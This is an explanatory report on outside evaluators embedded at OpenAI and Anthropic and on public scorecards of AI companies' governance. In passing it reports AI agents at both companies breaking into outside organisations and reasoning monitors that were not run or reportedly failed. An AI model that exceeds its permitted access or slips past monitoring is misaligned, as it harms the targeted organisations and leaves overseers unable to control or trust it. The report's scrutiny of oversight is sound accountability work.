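OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could look bad.

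An embarrassing document is usually also confidential, so OpenAI could often find a permitted reason to remove it. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR and Redwood had no equivalent right in the summer trial.

The terms are stricter for conversations with employees. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

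Asking OpenAI to attest is sensible because an employee may misremember an event or know only part of the story, and a formal statement gives outsiders something they can hold the company to. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence that Apollo would find hardest to get elsewhere. An evaluator can see from computer logs that a test continued after an alert, but would probably have to ask the people who were there why nobody stopped it.

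### Reading a redacted report

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors stopped working for two weeks and that managers knew but let people keep using the model. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. What the public learns would depend on OpenAI's answer and on what else Apollo can find.

| What happens | What Apollo could publish | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
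| OpenAI attests to the whole account | The failure and the managers' knowledge of it | OpenAI accepts both facts |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the failure in the logs | The failure, perhaps without the logs, and the refusal | The monitor failed, but it is unclear who knew |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo finds no other evidence | The refusal, and how it limits Apollo's conclusion about detection | A question about detection remains open |

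In the last case, the employee might be wrong, or OpenAI's lawyers might be refusing to make formal statements about who knew what while California is suing the company, so one refusal doesn't show that OpenAI is hiding something terrible. Several refusals on the same subject would be more worrying, particularly if Apollo wrote that it could not reach a conclusion without the missing facts.

A report that records no refusals could also mislead. Employees may say as little as possible because they know that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute partly about their contacts with outside organisations. Apollo could help by publishing how many people it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved and how many agreed to talk.

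Redactions matter most when they remove the evidence for a reassuring conclusion. If Apollo finds that training did not reward subversion but has to cut the training records from its report, outsiders can't check its reasoning. They would have to rely on Apollo's competence and independence, as shareholders rely on an auditor who has seen accounts they haven't. That may be enough if Apollo writes that the removed records fully supported the conclusion. If it warns that readers can't judge the conclusion without those records, a customer would be wise to treat the conclusion as unproven. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess, and that list may be the best place to start reading.

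Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can study at least one of them. If it found a serious fault in an internal research model like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, its public report could be accurate and reassuring about the released models but omit its most important finding. Readers might still get a warning, because Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

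### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees the access it had pledged. They have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

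Anthropic can still ask METR to remove information in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the kind of information it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo can talk freely only to people the company has approved.

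Only METR has this access so far. Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators:

- In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological safety, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval.
- In the top tier, METR has access close to an employee's.

When Anthropic announces that outsiders have evaluated a model, a partner should therefore ask which tier they belonged to. A favourable review from the lowest tier might have become public only because the company liked it.

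Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank inspectors have legal powers and METR works by agreement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a company of this size, and points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access also brings an employee-level volume of documents. METR will have to choose a few subjects, and its reports would be easier to interpret if they listed what the team did not have time to examine.

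### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the pledge to pause

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, its own assessments of the dangers of its models, under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Outside review of such work predates METR's embedded team. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records its review of Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, an early attempt to assess whether a model might act against the company's interests.

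A reviewer of a company's report usually starts with the company's questions and evidence. METR can now choose an incident or practice at Anthropic and publish its own assessment, which outsiders can compare with the company's. If Anthropic judged a risk to be low and METR disagreed, a customer could see which evidence they disagreed about. Agreement between them would be more convincing if METR had examined the underlying records as well as the finished report.

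However, the February 2026 policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. If METR concluded that a new model's safeguards were too weak, nothing would stop automatically, and Anthropic's managers and directors would have to decide what to do.

Holden Karnofsky described a pressure to play down dangers. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch would feel less of it, so a promise to pause might have been easier to trust if METR had been working inside Anthropic. But Anthropic dropped the promise about eight months before it announced METR's access, so the two were never in place at the same time. Outsiders may now get better warnings from inside the company but have less assurance that it will act on them.

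### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

The evidence so far suggests that the outside evaluators don't have the access employees have. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can point out things evaluators didn't know to look for. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

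Former OpenAI researchers make a similar complaint. Tomek Korbak, one of the three OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access and are not hired to do a specific job. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the evaluators' published terms support their main point.

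Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and has set different terms for each. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

OpenAI replied that this is a first phase. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said embedded evaluations had no standards yet and the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

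A company can reasonably start with a trial, especially when outsiders will handle secrets that competitors want. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company has reason to worry about what METR's staff might reveal to the other. OpenAI's published protocols include sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month before OpenAI announced its agreements, which weakens the argument that OpenAI had no model to follow.

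OpenAI also linked its programme to the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge. He fears that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, but he still welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. These standards could help outsiders judge the next phase. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts four months, and its agreement with Transluce lasts six weeks. Apollo's two reports could meet the standard for frequency while its team is there, but no one has promised to continue the work afterwards. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second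 assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. If it goes ahead on those terms, OpenAI will have some evidence that the first phase was more than a way to lower expectations.

### Can evaluators examine leaders' decisions or brief the board?

None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and Mowshowitz considers this gap especially important. METR may find that a model misbehaved during training, but its task does not include finding out which executive heard about it or why training continued. The second Transluce assessment should come closer to filling the gap, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

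Transluce also has access to some of OpenAI's directors through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which will receive the unredacted findings from OpenAI. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and the committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if that isn't enough. This would give the committee's members a source of information besides managers, and make it harder for them to claim that nobody had told them about a problem in the report.

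The other evaluators' findings should reach directors too if OpenAI keeps its promise under the White House Accord to send assessors' reports to a board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence the companies' decisions. A director who could question Apollo's team without managers present would be better able than one who only read its report to tell whether a redaction or a cautious sentence concealed a serious disagreement.

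METR has more room to examine decisions at Anthropic because it can publish assessments of incidents and safety practices. After a failed test, it could ask who approved the next one and what that person knew. CNA and UA.News do not mention any right to read board minutes or brief directors under the agreement. Anthropic can also ask METR to remove privileged material, which would probably include a law firm's findings about a chief executive's honesty. In a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, METR might therefore be unable to publish what the lawyers had found, even if it was working inside Anthropic at the time.

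## Public scorecards of AI companies' governance

Few customers have time to read every company's safety framework, charter and whistleblowing policy, and hardly any can send people to work inside a laboratory, as METR does. Scorecards condense those documents into a grade. Two of the most detailed are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and a paper by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Both rely mainly on what companies publish, so they measure a company's promises better than its conduct.

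### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and other researchers' work. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. The institute still listed this edition on its homepage in early December.

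Governance and accountability is one of the six domains, so it makes up a sixth of the overall score. It has four indicators:

- whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit
- how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes
- how good that policy is
- how it has treated employees who raised concerns

Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, but the index sets no fixed weights, so a reviewer can still give legal structure the most weight. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Outsiders therefore can't work out why Anthropic got a B for governance and OpenAI a C.

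| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | D- |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | F |

One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ is worth 2.3.

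Future of Life Institute staff produced the whistleblowing figures by scoring each policy on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously and appeal. Google scored almost as well as Anthropic even though the institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind. Google's score is based mainly on its own survey answers, which the institute acknowledges it cannot verify. None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so AI companies could too.

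The evidence on company structure is much thinner. Reviewers got several paragraphs on OpenAI and Anthropic, but the entry for Meta was "For-profit company", and the one for Google DeepMind added only that it is part of Google. The Future of Life Institute had used the same two descriptions in the previous edition. Reviewers could not learn from them who elects Meta's directors or who at Google could stop a release. The OpenAI entry mentions the company's Safety and Security Committee but not that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on its board. The Anthropic entry describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust but predates the prospectus, which revealed that the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote.

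The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's defence of its GPT-5.3-Codex release. Readers can't check whether her grades were unusually harsh, though her role at Encode doesn't make them wrong.

### Scoring the companies' safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read only one document from each of 12 companies, its safety framework. They scored it on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets one of seven scores:

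- 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject
- 10% or 25% for a brief or partial treatment
- 50% for a moderate one with important gaps
- 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90% or 100% for an excellent or exemplary one

A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Governance counts for a quarter of the total score, and the researchers weighted its criteria by how important they thought each one was.

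| Group of governance criteria | What earns points | A leading example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Named people responsible for risks, a management risk committee, rules for approving releases, emergency procedures | G42's risk committee (90%) |
| Advice and challenge | A senior risk officer, and advisers who can question managers | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (90%) |
| Audit | Internal and external audits | G42's promise of yearly external audits (90%) |
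| Board oversight | A board committee for risk, or another body above management | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (90%) |
| Risk culture | Leaders' stated commitment, staff awareness, safe ways to report problems | Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel (90%) |
| Transparency | Publishing risks and the governance structure, and sharing information with peers and governments | Microsoft's account of its governance (90%) |

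No company does well in all six groups. OpenAI got 90% for its advisory group and its board committee but 0% for internal audit. A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may simply not have adopted existing practices.

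| Company | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

The researchers scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so its 34% doesn't reflect the later version that dropped the promise to pause.

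### How G42 earned 75% for describing its governance

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 75% on the criterion for reporting its governance structure to the public. Stelling and colleagues attribute the score to a section of G42's framework that describes specific bodies and how they interact.

Two passages they quote from the framework fit that description. In one, G42 sets up a "Frontier AI Governance Board" and lists its members as the general counsel, the head of technology risk and two executives in charge of responsible AI. In the other, it promises to produce internal reports on its models' capabilities "at least once every six months" and to share the results with this board and the company's executive leadership committee. Microsoft got 90% on the same criterion because it also explained how its framework fits into the rest of its corporate governance and promised a review every six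 months.

The criterion belongs to the transparency group, which has two others. G42 scored 50% for disclosing risks to the public and 90% for sharing information with other companies and governments. If each criterion counts for a third, the calculation is:

(50 + 75 + 90) ÷ 3 = 72%

A stricter scorer might have given G42's description 50%, which would lower the group's average to 63%. G42's overall score would fall by about two points at most, because governance counts for only a quarter of it. A disagreement over one criterion has little effect by itself, but a scorer who was consistently more generous to one company could change its rank.

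The 75% score is for a description, so it is not evidence that the Governance Board has ever met, received a report on time or stopped a model. The name "Governance Board" could also mislead, because its members are managers. G42 scored no more than 10% for oversight by its board of directors. To check whether the arrangement works, a partner could ask for the dates of the last two reports and the result of the yearly external audit G42 has promised.

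SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came second for governance, ahead of OpenAI. The researchers disclose this role and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But G42's framework may still have scored well because it reflects SaferAI's own view of what a good framework contains.

### Two schemes that ask less about governance

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index focuses on transparency about models rather than company governance. The Future of Life Institute cites the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions as a baseline for that transparency. A company could explain its models openly and still tell outsiders little about who controls it.

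The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary scheme in which companies answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk. Some questions concern accountability, such as whether the company uses outside experts and how test results lead to action. OpenAI's response, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), says that "relevant stakeholders", such as model developers, product teams and risk reviewers, review the results. An outsider couldn't tell from that answer who has the authority to stop a release.

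OpenAI also wrote that it evaluated advanced AI agents in real time, with monitoring that would "track and enforce safe behavior". In 2026, it admitted that it had not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The answer may have been accurate for the agents OpenAI had in April 2025, but it would have misled a customer who relied on it a year later.

### Do the scorecards agree?

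Only five companies appear in both main scorecards. Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on governance among those five, but they differ on the other three. The index ranks Google DeepMind third and xAI last. The SaferAI researchers reverse those two positions, though only four percentage points separate the bottom three.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scorers read different documents. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave xAI 75% for protecting employees who speak up, because xAI promises this protection in its framework. The institute looked for a full whistleblowing policy, found no public one and gave xAI 1 out of 10. The SaferAI researchers gave OpenAI only 25% because they saw no promise in its framework to protect employees from retaliation, but the institute read OpenAI's separate policy and gave the company full marks for its rules against retaliation.

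The researchers argue that such differences don't make the scorecards contradictory, because they measure different things. That is fair, but a customer who saw only one scorecard could easily reach the wrong conclusion about xAI or OpenAI. Agreement can also mislead, because the index's separate domain for safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Similar results there are not independent findings.

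### Do companies change because of their scores?

Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the previous index. Seven months later, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the meantime, Meta had published a more detailed framework and xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey.

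Meta's improvement may be due more to California's SB 53 than to the index. In its survey response, Meta said it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses almost the same words and requires large developers to provide such a channel.

There is better evidence that low scores don't stop companies from weakening their promises. SaferAI had been rating companies since 2024, yet in 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind removed details of how it would monitor models after release. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. They credited Anthropic with publicly explaining why it had dropped its promise to pause, but one of the index's reviewers thought dropping it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

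### Good writing and good conduct

xAI scored 75% with the SaferAI researchers for promising to publish its risk assessments. It had also released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. The researchers mention this themselves, as an example of a company that didn't follow through, but it doesn't lower the score because they judged only the framework.

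A company can also adopt a practice without getting credit for it. All 12 companies scored 0% on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report findings without interference. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR publish assessments without its approval, subject to some redactions. Under the paper's rules, this would not raise Anthropic's score unless it also wrote the promise into its framework.

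Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should make these commitments publicly, so a vague framework deserves a low score even if the company behaves well in private. They also point out that nobody can tell whether a company's documents reflect how careful it is unless an independent auditor inspects the company.

The index can consider a company's conduct when it becomes public. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7, not far behind OpenAI's, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it. Reviewers can only consider such conduct if someone has complained. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether to credit them for that. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

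### High scores before the 2026 incidents

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 index, partly because of its work with outside testers. The results were public by 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The first warning inside OpenAI came in late May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but nobody outside the company knew about it.

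The index's reviewers did note that outside testing of an OpenAI model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, and the institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it begins. A reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed this. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment was only a C+, so it ranked first among companies the reviewers thought were doing poorly.

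The SaferAI researchers gave OpenAI's board committee a score of 90%, which is harder to defend as a guide to what happened. The framework lets the committee review decisions and demand information, and lets the board reverse decisions, but OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't show that any director knew about the earlier warnings.

Anthropic, which leads both scorecards, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) raises a more serious case, a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an attack that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, but the company got the best grade for current harms.

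These cases don't show that high scores make accidents more likely, because OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable agents and may also disclose more of what goes wrong. There are also too few companies and incidents to calculate a reliable connection between scores and accidents. But a customer shouldn't assume that a company in first place will avoid serious accidents.

### No scorecard measures leadership stability

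Neither main scorecard covers how likely a company's leaders are to stay or how the company would replace them. The closest measure in the index is "departures linked to safety governance", one of six kinds of evidence for how a company treats employees who raise concerns. This would include a safety researcher who resigned in protest, but not a finance chief who left for a competitor.

Someone could build a basic measure from public data:

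- how long the chief executive, the directors and the head of safety have served
- how many of them left in the past two years, and what reasons they gave
- who can remove the chief executive and the directors, and by what vote
- whether the board says it has an emergency succession plan

Much of the evidence for a governance scorecard would come from charters, SEC filings and company announcements. The results would differ sharply between companies. OpenAI lost five of its six directors in November 2023, while all seven members of Anthropic's Founder LLC were still at the company when it went public.

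Such a measure should be separate from a safety grade, because a founder who could never lose a vote would score well no matter how he handled safety warnings. It would also leave out informal power, such as the staff support that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.
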